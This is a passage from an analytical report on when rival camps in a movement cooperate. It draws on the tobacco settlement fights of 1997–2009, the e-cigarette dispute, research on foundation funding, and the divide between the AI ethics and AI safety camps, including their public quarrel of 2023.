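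The negotiators announced their proposal on 20 June 1997, and *Tobacco Legislation in the 105th Congress* (Redhead and Austin-Lane, 1998) sets out its terms. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and $15 billion a year after that. They would give up outdoor advertising, vending machines and cartoon characters, and open a public collection of their internal documents. They would also accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose authority over cigarettes they were disputing in court. But before the FDA could order a cut in nicotine, it would have to show that the cut reduced health risks and would not create a black market.

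In return, the companies wanted protection from lawsuits, which only Congress could grant. The deal would have ended the states' cases and all class actions, in which many people sue together, and banned new ones. Class actions gave smokers enough resources to match the companies in court. Individuals could still have sued for compensation, but for past conduct they could not have sought punitive damages, which are extra sums meant to punish a company. Total damages in any year could not have exceeded a third of the companies' payment for that year, or about $5 billion once the payments reached $15 billion.

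### The arguments for and against

Matthew Myers, a lawyer at the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, had joined the talks that April as an adviser to the attorneys general. Supporters of the deal pointed out that the industry had lost only one case in nearly 40 years of litigation, so the right to sue might be worth little. They also thought the chance for a deal would pass. The state lawsuits had pushed down tobacco shares, and investors wanted the companies to settle.

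The best-known opponent was Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine in San Francisco who had published leaked industry documents. In a 1997 CorpWatch interview, *Dr. Stan Glantz on The Tobacco Settlement*, he argued that state courts could have delivered all the deal's health measures. He wanted damages to bankrupt the companies, which would also stop them from expanding abroad.

Mississippi had just settled its own case for about $3 billion, and Glantz calculated that a national deal on the same terms would be worth $3 trillion. That figure is much too high, because he compared the whole country's medical costs from smoking with only the part of Mississippi's costs paid by its programme for poor patients.

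Local campaigners had been winning stricter laws in states and cities, and they expected industry lobbyists to slip preemption, a national law's overriding of state laws, into a complicated federal bill. Other opponents feared that more industries would ask Congress for the same protection. The negotiators had anticipated this and stated in their text, reproduced in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Tobacco Industry-State Attorneys General Settlement of June 20, 1997* (1997), that the limit on punitive damages was "not intended to have precedential effect", though that would hardly have stopped another industry from asking.

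Myers's and Glantz's sides differed mostly over how far to trust the companies and Congress, and their positions don't match the near-term-harm and long-term-risk camps. Myers's side wanted rules soon, but mainly to prevent a new generation from taking up smoking. Glantz's side saw lawsuits as the best long-term restraint on the industry, though lawsuits were also the way for people who were already sick to get compensation.

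### ENACT and Save Lives, Not Tobacco

By the autumn of 1997 the movement was forming two national coalitions. Tobacco-Free Kids organised ENACT (Effective National Action to Control Tobacco), which included the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Medical Association. In October, opponents of legal protection for the industry formed Save Lives, Not Tobacco, which grew to more than 350 organisations, most of them state and local groups with little money. The American Lung Association was the only large national health charity that rejected legal protection outright.

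ENACT took no public position on protection for the companies for months, then said in early 1998 that it would judge any bill "in its entirety". Its opponents took this to mean that it was willing to bargain over this protection. Some of its own members were against doing so. The American Medical Association's governing body, for example, had voted against special protection for the industry.

Glantz, a hostile source, said that the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health funder, had set up Tobacco-Free Kids with the cancer and heart charities. That would fit the idea of channelling, but it doesn't show that the foundation chose Myers's position.

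The way Myers joined the talks caused much of the anger. The whole movement had condemned an earlier round of secret negotiations in 1996, and Glantz recalled a meeting that autumn at which health campaigners strongly agreed not to take part. Myers went anyway, without telling most of them. Protesters later handed out flyers with his picture under the word "wanted". Some colleagues defended him, arguing that nobody could stop the talks, so an experienced health advocate might as well take part.

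Two respected doctors might have brought the divided groups together. C. Everett Koop had been surgeon general, the government's chief public health spokesman, and David Kessler had led the FDA when it first claimed authority over cigarettes. At the request of members of Congress, they assembled a committee from across the movement, which concluded in July 1997 that the deal fell far short of good policy. Oncology NEWS International's *Health Groups Take United Stand on Tobacco Legislation* reports that the major health groups later endorsed most of the committee's recommendations, so there was wide agreement on what the law should do about smoking.

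Koop and Kessler were less able to mediate over legal protection because they opposed any concession. Koop publicly declined to be ENACT's spokesman. A White House memo in the Domestic Policy Council's files described ENACT's members as "generally more moderate" than the two doctors. On 17 February 1998, Koop and Kessler held a press conference to show a united front, and Kessler spoke in his statement of "a united voice" (Domestic Policy Council, 1998). Five ENACT members surprised them by releasing a letter, signed by Myers, that accepted a bill dealing with the industry's liability "in some limited way".

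### The defeat of the McCain bill

Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican, introduced a bill that at first copied the 1997 proposal. By the time it reached the Senate floor in May 1998, it required much more of the companies and gave them less.

| Term | June 1997 proposal | McCain bill on the Senate floor |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a pack | Up about 62 cents | Up about $1.10 over five years |
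| Yearly fine for missing youth smoking targets | Up to $2 billion | Up to $4 billion, raised to $7 billion by amendment |
| Class actions | Banned | Those based on addiction settled, with future addiction claims banned |
| Yearly limit on damages | A third of the annual payment | $8 billion |

The price mattered because teenagers buy fewer cigarettes when prices rise. Redhead and Austin-Lane estimated that an increase of 62 cents a pack might reduce underage smoking by up to 20 percent, a third of the deal's ten-year target. Health groups therefore wanted an increase of $1.50. The Senate rejected that amount, and Koop accused the White House of "cowardice" for not lobbying for it, according to California Healthline's *Senate Rejects $1.50 Per Pack Tax Hike*.

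The companies abandoned the McCain bill, saying it would bankrupt them, and spent $40 million to $50 million on advertisements that called it a tax increase. The health groups could afford almost no response. Bloch and colleagues give the lower spending figure, and the Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill* gives the higher one.

Save Lives campaigned for an amendment to remove the industry's remaining legal protections, which President Clinton opposed because he thought it would endanger the bill. An attempt to block the amendment failed by a wide margin. Some of the senators who voted to keep it were Republicans who hoped it would cause the whole bill to fail. Other senators added tax cuts, which took money from health programmes, and a limit on legal fees that would have discouraged lawyers from suing the industry.

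On 17 June supporters won 57 votes to end debate, three fewer than they needed, and the Senate sent the bill back to committee. Both coalitions condemned the result, but some members of Save Lives were privately relieved. The coalitions had by then been in what the outcome scale classes as open opposition for about eight months, though they wanted many of the same rules.

### Did the split kill the bill?

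Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and longtime anti-smoking campaigner, thought that refusing to compromise had cost the movement a great opportunity. In his 2001 book *Smoke in Their Eyes*, he argued that the movement's own leaders had dealt the "killing blows" (quoted in Publishers Weekly). Pertschuk knew Myers well and wrote partly to defend him, but he acknowledged that Myers had kept important allies uninformed. *What Were They Smoking*, a 2001 Washington Monthly review by a journalist who had covered the events, largely agrees with Pertschuk about the lost opportunity.

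In *Smoke in their eyes*, a review in *Tobacco Control*, Shatenstein accepts Pertschuk's account of the personalities but not his verdict. Shatenstein objects that Pertschuk did not interview Glantz and gave too little weight to Myers's secret decision to attend. After that, former allies would no longer follow Myers. Bloch and colleagues mainly blame Congress and the industry, but concede that the movement's failure to unite made things worse.

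The final vote supports Bloch and colleagues. Only two Democrats voted against ending debate, according to California Healthline's *Parliamentary Move Finally Kills Senate Bill*. The other 40 votes against came from Republicans, whom the health groups had little power to persuade. Pertschuk's argument is stronger for the months before the vote. Opponents of the deal helped to reduce the legal protection offered to the companies, which then withdrew and paid for the advertisements. A united movement might have kept the companies in the deal by supporting something closer to the original terms. But such a bill would also have struggled in the Senate, where only 19 members had voted against a symbolic resolution opposing immunity.

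### The settlement with the states

In November 1998 the tobacco companies settled with the remaining 46 states for $206 billion. The agreement restricted outdoor advertising and required the companies to keep documents from the lawsuits on a public website for ten years (Vermont Attorney General's Office, 2019). It also paid for "truth", a national campaign that discouraged young people from smoking. It resolved the states' claims but did not bar smokers from suing. It did not give the FDA authority over tobacco (CNN Money, *$206B tobacco deal unveiled*, 1998).

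Glantz had therefore been partly right. State lawsuits produced money, documents and limits on advertising without Congress granting the industry immunity, but they produced less money than he expected. Even with the $40 billion that four states had won in earlier settlements, the total was about two-thirds of the 1997 offer. State governments also spent much of it on things other than tobacco prevention. *Cost-Effectiveness of Using Mass Media to Prevent Tobacco Use among Youth*, a study of the "truth" campaign, praises the campaign but finds that states severely underfund prevention.

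Myers had been right that regulation required an act of Congress. In August 1998 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never given the FDA authority over tobacco, and Congress did not do so until 2009.

### The 2009 law and Philip Morris

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which Congress passed in June 2009, put the FDA's 1996 limits on marketing to young people into effect. It required large graphic warnings and let states and cities regulate tobacco advertising again. It also gave the FDA power to review new products before they went on sale and to reduce nicotine levels, but not to cut nicotine to zero or ban cigarettes.

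Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) wrote in *Compromise or Capitulation?* that FDA regulation of tobacco had broad but not unanimous support among health professionals. They praised parts of the law but objected to the compromise behind it, which health organisations had made with Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker. In their view, the company wanted a law that would preserve its lead over competitors and let it repair its reputation by selling "FDA regulated" products. They also criticised the law's exemption for menthol, which is in about 70 percent of the cigarettes smoked by African Americans, and the industry's three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific committee.

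Glantz and colleagues cited earlier bargains to support their case. In 1965 Congress required warning labels but barred states from restricting cigarette advertising, and the labels then helped companies defend themselves in court. A 1970 compromise took cigarette advertisements off television and radio, but the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to carry disappeared too. By contrast, health groups won smoke-free flights without the industry's consent. But smoke-free flights threatened the companies far less than federal control of cigarettes, so they are weak evidence of what else Congress would have passed without that consent.

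Their long list of the law's flaws does not include a limit on lawsuits, which was the main issue in 1997. That may be why the 2009 compromise caused no comparable split. Supporters had kept the regulation but dropped the limit on lawsuits, which most of their former opponents could not accept.

### The dispute over e-cigarettes

An e-cigarette heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour. It burns no tobacco, so smokers who switch completely avoid the smoke that causes most smoking-related disease. People who put today's adult smokers first therefore want e-cigarettes to be easy to get and pleasant to use. Others, who put young people first, fear that sweet flavours will addict teenagers who would never have smoked, and that decades of vaping may cause harm nobody has yet had time to observe.

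These two positions match the near-term-harm and long-term-risk camps better than the sides in the 1997 quarrel did. The match is still imperfect, because a teenager who is already addicted is being harmed now.

A company must show the FDA that its product benefits public health, which in practice means helping adults to quit or switch without attracting teenagers. In May 2026 the agency authorised fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes for the first time. ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) describes the agency's reasons. In a three-month study, smokers who tried products from Glas, a small Los Angeles company, were much more likely to switch completely from cigarettes, but the mango and blueberry versions did not work significantly better than a tobacco-flavoured one.

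The study is evidence for e-cigarettes as a substitute for smoking, but not for allowing fruit flavours. The FDA's memo did not give the number of smokers in the study, and three months is too short to show whether they stayed off cigarettes. The case for menthol is stronger, because Juul and NJOY showed that adults using their menthol products were significantly more likely to cut down or quit than those using tobacco flavours.

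On the other side, nearly 6 percent of American middle and high school students vape, according to the Associated Press' *How parents can talk to their kids about vaping* (2026). The figure doesn't measure how many of them would otherwise have smoked. The FDA reasoned that few young people would use Glas's products, because the buyer has to unlock each device with a phone app that checks age. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network, the society's lobbying arm, still opposed the new authorisations in *FDA’s Authorization of New Flavored E-Cigarette Products Threatens Progress* (2026), the day after the FDA announced them.

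Campaigners also remember how the industry responded to early evidence about lung cancer. *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes*, a paper urging caution, recounts that companies kept selling cigarettes and added filtered and low-tar versions. More recently, Philip Morris International fully funded a foundation that promoted a "smoke-free world", according to TobaccoTactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*. People who recommend switching can therefore look like the industry's allies, and the old argument about compromise gets mixed up with the new one about whom to protect. Company funding is a good reason to check a study closely, but it doesn't show whether smokers benefit from switching.

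By 2026, groups that had opposed each other over the 1997 deal were working together. In May the FDA said it would not prioritise enforcement against certain unauthorised e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches while it reviewed their makers' applications. In July the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the American Lung Association, the American Heart Association and the cancer society's lobbying arm jointly sued the agency, as Reuters' *US FDA sued for allowing unauthorized vaping products* (2026) reported. They argued that the policy could keep thousands of products popular with young people on sale indefinitely. This counts as a joint campaign on the outcome scale, but the groups involved now all put young people first.

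The companies were also in court. In August a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA had in effect made a rule against flavoured e-cigarettes without the required public consultation, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*. *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026) reported that the case concerned more than 1.2 million products. Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, had endorsed the 2009 law, but in 2026 its vaping and nicotine pouch subsidiaries were challenging the FDA's rule on authorising new products, complaining that slow reviews held back their products while illegal Chinese ones flooded the market, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*.

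## Which conditions went with cooperation in these six histories?

The six histories contain at least sixteen episodes, because camps that cooperated over one measure often worked separately or fought over the next. In the table, a question mark shows a doubtful entry, and "unclear" means the evidence is inconclusive. The dispute over e-cigarettes has no row because the groups that sued together in 2026 all put young people first.

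| Episode | Outcome | Duration | Shared remedy | Outside threat | Legislative window | Shared institution or bridge builder | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1957–63 | Joint campaign | 6 years | Yes, but the partial ban did more about fallout | Nuclear tests, Cuban crisis | 1963 | Pauling, SANE | Federal grant for the tooth survey, otherwise unclear |
| Reactors and bombs, 1977–80 | Joint campaign | About 3 years | Partly | New reactors, Three Mile Island | None | Mobilization for Survival | Quaker staff and offices? |
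| Freeze and reactor opponents, 1980–87 | Parallel work | About 7 years | No | Arms build-up | 1983, for a non-binding vote | Some shared members | Foundations and large donors, for the Freeze |
| Nuclear ban treaty, from 2013 | Joint campaign | 13 years, continuing | Yes, in separate articles | Existing arsenals? | 2016–17 | ICAN | Mostly Norway until about 2015 |
| Radiation compensation, 2024–25 | Parallel work? | Unclear | No | Expiry of the old law | 2024 and 2025 | Union of Concerned Scientists | Unclear |
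| DDT, 1965–72 | Parallel work | 7 years | Partly | Growers, pesticide makers | 1971–72? | One farmworker in an EDF case | Unclear |
| Arizona pesticides, mid-1980s | Joint campaign | Unclear | Yes? | Drift into suburbs | 1986 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Methyl bromide, after 1987 | Joint campaign | Unclear | Yes | Growers' resistance | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Organophosphates, from 2005 | Joint campaign | At least 17 years | Yes | Pesticide makers | None, mostly lawsuits | NRDC and farmworkers' lawyers | Far less than the industry's |
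| California carbon market, from 2008 | Open opposition | At least 9 years | No? | Unclear | 2006 law, 2017 extension? | None known | Mostly to large climate groups? |
| Federal climate bill, 2009–10 | Open opposition from some groups | About a year | No? | Tea Party, coal and oil states | 2009–10 | USCAP, without environmental justice groups | Large grants to professional national groups |
| Copenhagen, 2007–09 | Parallel work | About 2 years | No? | Unclear | December 2009 | Friends of the Earth, which did not mediate | Unclear |
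| New York climate law, 2019 | Joint campaign | Start unclear, continuing in 2025 | Yes | Unclear | From November 2018 | NY Renews | Park Foundation, dates unclear |
| Federal permitting bill, 2022 | Open opposition? | Months | No | Unclear | Autumn 2022 | None known | Unclear |
| Tobacco settlement, 1997–98 | Open opposition | About 8 months | Partly | Tobacco companies | 1997–98 | Koop and Kessler, unsuccessfully | Robert Wood Johnson Foundation? |
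| Tobacco regulation, 2009 | Joint campaign? | Unclear | Yes? | Tobacco companies, except Philip Morris | 2009 | Unclear | Unclear |

The two sides campaigned together in eight episodes, worked in parallel in four and openly opposed each other in four. The tobacco rows are weaker evidence than the rest because the sides in those disputes don't match the two camps well.

### Shared remedies

Cooperation went with a shared remedy more closely than with any other condition. Seven of the eight joint campaigns had or probably had one, and none of the other eight episodes clearly did. The eighth joint campaign, the Mobilization for Survival, proposed a ban on reactors that would only partly have served the campaign against nuclear weapons.

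The grape contracts of 1970 are the best evidence that a shared remedy isn't enough to produce cooperation. The contracts banned DDT and parathion, which served both camps, yet EDF and the farmworkers' union did not campaign together for the ban. The union could win the contracts through a strike and a boycott, and EDF was busy in court.

Cooperation may also depend on whether one text includes both camps' demands. The 2017 nuclear treaty covered disarmament and help for survivors, and New York's law covered carbon emissions and local pollution. California passed two separate laws in 2017, one for the carbon market and one for polluted neighbourhoods, and many environmental justice groups still opposed the market. But these groups also disliked the contents of the market law, so combining the two laws might not have gained their support.

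### Outside threats

Twelve of the sixteen episodes involved an outside threat, or probably did. Only seven of those twelve were joint campaigns, so a threat is not enough to produce cooperation. Anti-smoking groups had a common enemy, knew each other well and wanted many of the same rules, but they still split over what to offer tobacco companies.

Threats seem to have encouraged cooperation more when they affected both camps directly. White suburban environmentalists in Arizona joined farmworkers after pesticides began drifting into the suburbs. Reagan's arms build-up, by contrast, made people more afraid of war but gave them no new reason to fear reactors. Opposition from coal and oil states endangered the 2009 climate bill, but environmental justice groups had little reason to save it.

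A later fight in California suggests that a common threat can unite camps on one measure while they remain opponents on another. A 2010 oil-industry referendum would have rolled back the state's climate laws. *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (Nisbet, 2018) reports that foundations successfully supported groups representing minority communities in defeating it. At the time, some environmental justice groups were suing the state over its plan to carry out one of those laws through carbon trading.

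### Why did some windows go with cooperation and others with splits?

Campaigners cooperated on the 1963 test ban and New York's 2019 law but split over the 1997 tobacco settlement and the 2009 climate bill, possibly because the first two served both camps' aims, while the other two traded one camp's aim for the other's.

This explanation fits New York but doesn't quite fit the test ban. The treaty did much more about fallout than about the arms race, yet SANE still campaigned for it, which suggests that an uneven deal is not enough by itself to split an alliance.

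It may matter more whether a deal takes away something one side already has. The 1997 tobacco settlement would have ended class actions. The climate bill would have removed the EPA's power to act on warming, according to Friends of the Earth. The 2022 permitting bill would have shortened the reviews that residents use to learn about projects and challenge them. The test ban took nothing comparable from disarmament campaigners. It allowed underground tests to continue, but those were already legal.

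The anti-smoking movement is the best test case because it faced two such deals. It split over the 1997 deal, which limited lawsuits. It had no comparable split over the 2009 law, which didn't limit lawsuits and gave states back some power over advertising. But other things had also changed by then. The courts had ruled that only Congress could give the FDA authority over tobacco, and the largest cigarette company now supported regulation.

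California's carbon market fits less well. When it opened, it took no legal right from people living near power plants, but environmental justice groups had opposed it since 2008 because they expected it to leave local air as dirty as before, or dirtier. A camp may also fight a measure that ignores its main problem. By contrast, the disarmament campaigners of 1963 could at least regard the test ban as a first step towards what they wanted.

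How people negotiated these deals may matter as much as the terms. USCAP wrote its climate blueprint without environmental justice groups, and Myers joined the tobacco talks without telling most of his colleagues. NY Renews, by contrast, had settled its members' demands before the final negotiations. Groups left out of the drafting are also more likely to lose from the result, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The response to Koop and Kessler's committee is some evidence that terms matter on their own, since the movement largely accepted the committee's health rules but still divided over legal protection for the companies.

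All four cases of open opposition involved a window, though California's was long and hard to date. This is partly true by definition, since campaigners can't try to defeat a proposal until someone makes one.

### Bridge builders and shared institutions

Most of the joint campaigns had a shared institution. This is weaker evidence than it looks that shared institutions lead to cooperation, because a long joint campaign usually needs an office and a name. The Mobilization and NY Renews were therefore partly results of cooperation. Other ties existed before the campaigns and could have helped cause them. Pauling, Commoner and Condon were working together before SANE had its name, and the Quaker organisation that housed the Mobilization's local offices was much older than the Mobilization. In the Arizona and methyl bromide campaigns, it is unclear whether the ties or the cooperation came first.

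Bridge builders also failed in some cases. Koop and Kessler could not reunite the anti-smoking groups, and Friends of the Earth did not mediate between the two coalitions in Copenhagen. ORS Impact's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025), a second literature scan by the same consultants, cites research that may help explain this. The research distinguishes policy entrepreneurs, who define a problem and build a team around it, from policy brokers, who manage conflict and negotiate solutions. Entrepreneurs started coalitions and kept them going, but brokers' work was not positively correlated with coalition building.

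Koop and Kessler were closer to brokers, since they began work after the 1997 deal had caused a quarrel. But people tend to call in brokers when relations are already bad, so the lack of a correlation doesn't show that mediation is useless.

### What does research on channelling find?

Little is known about who paid for most of these campaigns, so the best evidence on funding comes from studies of other movements. The strongest claim about channelling is that foundations serve a ruling elite. *Elitism Pluralism or Resource Dependency*, a study of environmental foundations in California, quotes a scholar who thought foundation grants ensured that change would be "gradual, moderate, and unambiguously controlled by society's dominant classes".

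In 1986 Jenkins and Eckert tested a milder version of this claim on the American civil rights movement. They combined newspaper reports of the movement's activities with funding data to see whether protest or funding came first and which organisations got the money. According to the lecture slides *Organizational Issues* (2014), protest came first. Outside money then went mainly to moderate organisations, especially after the mid-1960s. It fell after 1973, when the movement had become less disruptive.

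Foundations therefore strengthened the movement's moderate wing but did not start the movement. Jenkins and Eckert also found some grants to militant organisations that seemed intended to support rather than tame them. The money did not appear to distract the movement from the more militant Black Power agenda.

Haines found in 1984 that funding for moderate civil rights organisations increased between 1950 and 1970, and concluded that militant protest had contributed to the increase. If this is right, one wing of a movement can increase the other's funding without cooperating with it.

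Jenkins and Halcli studied foundation grants to social movements from 1953 to 1990 and also concluded that funding followed protest. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* quotes their description of foundation support as "overwhelmingly reactive to indigenous protest activism".

A funder can also change what an organisation works on. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Francis (2019) studied the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and its biggest donor, the Garland Fund. Francis used the minutes of NAACP board meetings from 1911 to 1940 to count how often the directors discussed racial violence, education, voting and labour. They discussed racial violence the most every year until 1931, but education then overtook it.

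In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, a leader of the NAACP and the only Black director of the Garland Fund, advised his fellow directors to put the campaign against lynching first. But most of the directors were white radicals, and the board preferred to support labour and education. In 1929 the Fund stopped accepting applications and began designing projects itself. It then offered the NAACP its largest donation yet, on condition that the NAACP work on education. The committee that oversaw the grant had three members from the Fund and two from the NAACP.

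Francis calls this "movement capture". The letters and minutes are good evidence that the donor pressed for the change, though they can't show what the NAACP would have done without the grant. The Fund's politics show that a donor doesn't have to be conservative to redirect a movement.

Researchers disagree more about environmental foundations. Much of the argument concerns the Energy Foundation, which several large foundations set up in 1991 to pool their grants for renewable power and energy efficiency. Critics alleged that when grantees questioned its goals, it warned them they could lose their funding. Nisbet recounts that Brulle and Jenkins, among others, argued in 2005 that such funders had created a climate movement of overly polite reformers who were poorly prepared to fight the fossil fuel industry over a national law.

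Delfin and Tang challenged this argument in 2007 by analysing grants from the Energy Foundation and other large donors. They found that these donors supported local activist groups as well as national centrist organisations, and a variety of strategies. Both sides could be partly right, because a foundation can fund many kinds of group and still give most of its money to a few professional ones.

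After the climate bill failed, critics urged foundations to support grassroots organising and poorer communities. Nisbet classified 2,502 grants, worth $557 million, that 19 foundations made for American climate and energy work between 2011 and 2015. He writes that 20 organisations received more than half of the money, although the sums he lists for them come to about 41 percent.

Some money did go to the kinds of work the critics wanted funded. The foundations gave $16 million to promote fairness for low-income and minority communities and $25 million for clean energy and energy-saving work in affordable housing, together about 7 percent of the total. They also gave $23 million for public mobilisation, but about $18 million of this went to the Nature Conservancy and the Partnership Project, which coordinated campaigns for major environmental groups. Nisbet chose the foundations partly for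 their influence and distinctive approaches, so these shares may not hold for climate funding as a whole.

Studies that count only grants may miss some of a foundation's influence. Elkind (2015), in *How Foundations’ Field-Building Helped the Reproductive Health Movement*, found that five foundations influenced the movement through other activities as well as grants.

### Do funders create cooperation or follow existing divisions?

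Some funders have paid groups to work together. The Garfield Foundation gave $2.5 million in 2003 to start RE-AMP, a clean energy network in the Midwest. Its members have included a jobs council, a forest group and a religious organisation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Unlikely Partners Tackle Big Issues and Gain Fresh Insights* (2015). By 2015 the network had defeated more than two dozen proposed coal plants. The Beldon Fund says it gave isolated environmental groups money to plan projects together, then paid them to carry the projects out. But funders have an interest in presenting their grants as successful, and neither example shows what the groups would have done without the money.

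The evidence from the six histories is thinner. Norway paid for most of ICAN's work, but a doctors' organisation had launched the campaign three years before a ban became a key aim of Norway's government. Climate Advocacy Lab's *The Lab's Funder Collaborative* says NY Renews is a long-time grantee of the Park Foundation, but doesn't say when the first grant came. In both cases the money may have enlarged an alliance that others had started.

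Funding can also help keep groups separate. In Nisbet's data, the Kresge Foundation supplied $9 million of the $16 million for climate justice, while the MacArthur Foundation gave NRDC $3 million to work on federal limits for power plants. When different donors pay for each camp's work, neither camp needs the other's help to raise money. In the 1980s, by contrast, disarmament groups were competing for many of the same donors, so they stressed their differences.

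The order of events suggests that funders seldom start an alliance or a split, but can make either much larger. The Southwest Organizing Project sent its angry letter to the large environmental organisations in 1990, seventeen years before *Design to Win* advised foundations to pay for a campaign for a carbon cap. Foundations then strengthened one side of the existing split by helping EDF and NRDC take part in USCAP.

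### What can six chosen histories show?

A few cases can disprove a simple rule. The tobacco dispute shows that a common enemy doesn't always unite a movement, and the Mobilization shows that camps can campaign together without a legislative window. But these cases can't show how often a condition leads to cooperation, mainly because they are well known.

Suppose that 100 bills would each have served two camps, but the camps campaigned together for only 10 of them. The other 90 attracted little attention, and nobody wrote their histories. A historian who studied the 10 joint campaigns would find a shared remedy in every one. But someone who predicted a joint campaign whenever a bill offered a shared remedy would be wrong for 90 of the 100 bills.

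Research on whether movements influence politics has a similar bias towards famous cases. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, reviewed 45 articles that analysed 54 movements or organisations. More than half of these belonged to five large families of American movements, such as labour and civil rights. Researchers found weak influence or none in 12.5 percent of cases from the three most heavily reported families, and weak, no or negative influence in 43 percent of all other cases. Someone who read only about the best-known movements would therefore think movements succeed more often than they do.

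It is also hard to separate causes that occur together. New York had a shared remedy, a window, a broad coalition and foundation money, so we can't tell from its success which of these mattered. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and there are only sixteen episodes here, many involving the same people and organisations. ORS Impact had the same difficulty with its list of ten conditions for a coalition's success, because the effect of each often depended on the others.

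Hindsight is probably the most serious problem for the finding about shared remedies. The 1963 treaty is easy to describe as a shared remedy because both camps supported it. If they had fought over the same text, a historian could have said that it traded disarmament for clean milk, and quoted Feld's remark that it was an arms-control disaster.

Explaining an outcome is easier than predicting it because some causes can't be foreseen. In April 1960 an informed observer might have predicted a much broader test ban than the one governments signed three years later. The U-2 incident that May is now an obvious part of why the broader ban failed, but nobody could have forecast it.

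### A better test

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by starting with proposals instead of famous campaigns. They could list every bill on pesticides that a legislature considered over thirty years, including those that nobody campaigned for. People who did not know what had happened to each bill would then use only documents written before the vote to judge what the bill offered each camp and what it took away. A separate team would record whether the camps had cooperated, and would date the grants and personal ties to rule out any that came after the cooperation began.

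Amenta and colleagues recommend comparing several movements over long periods, or a few similar movements with very different results. They also favour fuzzy-set analysis, a version of the qualitative comparative analysis that McCammon and Van Dyke used on coalitions. It lets researchers score a condition anywhere from 0 to 1 instead of just yes or no, so the partial test ban might get 0.6 as a shared remedy. The main obstacle is the labour, since most information on what movements did has to come from archives.

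Researchers should then work out a rule from half of the bills and test it on the other half, or publish forecasts for bills that are still pending. One rule to test is that campaigners split when a deal takes away something one side already has, but can stay together when it only gives one side less than it wanted. Testing this rule requires new cases because it was drawn from these sixteen episodes.

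## How divided are the people who work on AI's present harms and on its long-term risks?

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) also form two camps. Researchers who study the harm AI systems already do, such as making biased decisions about jobs and prison sentences, usually call their field AI ethics. Those who study the risk that much more capable systems could escape human control or cause a catastrophe usually call theirs AI safety. The two groups rarely write papers together, and since 2023 they have argued in public over which problems deserve attention.

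The names "safety" and "ethics" are both open to dispute. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object that defining "safety" as only preventing human extinction leaves out people endangered by biased policing software. The safety camp is also working on ethics, since protecting future generations is an ethical aim.

### How the two fields began

AI safety grew out of a community that wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the field to the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list where the teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky became prominent. By 2001 Yudkowsky was trying to work out how to make superhuman AI benevolent, and he never found an answer that satisfied him. His writing led to LessWrong, an online forum that took the danger of such AI seriously long before most people did.

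In the 2010s effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, took up AI's long-term risks because they reasoned that human extinction would also prevent every future life. Open Philanthropy, which gives away money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, made AI risk one of its official causes in 2016.

AI ethics took shape in universities and technology companies in the mid-2010s. According to Justen, it gained momentum from research in 2016 that found racial bias in facial recognition and in software used for prison sentencing. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of its leading figures, helped develop model cards, documents that describe what an AI model is for and how well it works. Google fired Gebru in 2020. The field's institutions include the AI Now Institute and an annual conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

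Roytburg and Miller (2025) argue in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that the two fields also explain failures differently. Suppose a hiring program keeps rejecting qualified women. A safety researcher would tend to ask why the program pursued the wrong objective. An ethics researcher would tend to ask who chose the objective, what past discrimination was in the data, and whether the employer should use such a program at all.

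Bristow and colleagues think much of the disagreement stems from different views of how likely people are to lose control of AI. The safety camp expects someone will eventually be able to build systems nobody can control. The ethics camp has mostly considered this so unlikely in the foreseeable future that it should not affect policy. People who disagree about that will also disagree about how urgent the problem is and how much to spend on it.

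### The quarrel of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that the letter drew attention to speculative risks and disregarded harm the industry was already causing. They included Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others who wrote the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with them. The title compares language models to parrots that repeat patterns of words without understanding them.

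Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories included the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building the technology. In June the journal *Nature* replied in an editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

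Some of the complaints were personal. Ethics researchers described the safety camp as a small, wealthy and mostly white group, and some traced its ideas to eugenics. They also said that companies had punished people for raising present harms, and that safety researchers dismissed those harms as "pet issues". Safety researchers complained that critics called them a religion instead of answering their arguments, and mocked language models as "spicy autocorrect" without considering what they might become. Bristow and colleagues, who collected these complaints, withheld some of their sources because the subject was sensitive, so readers can't check them all.

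The camps' concerns have since moved closer together. Justen reports that after 2023 the safety camp took up job losses, child safety and the concentration of power in a few companies. Many people concerned with bias joined a wider left-leaning opposition to AI, which also objects to its use of water, energy and copyrighted work. By then both camps distrusted the companies and wanted more regulation.

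### Who writes papers with whom?

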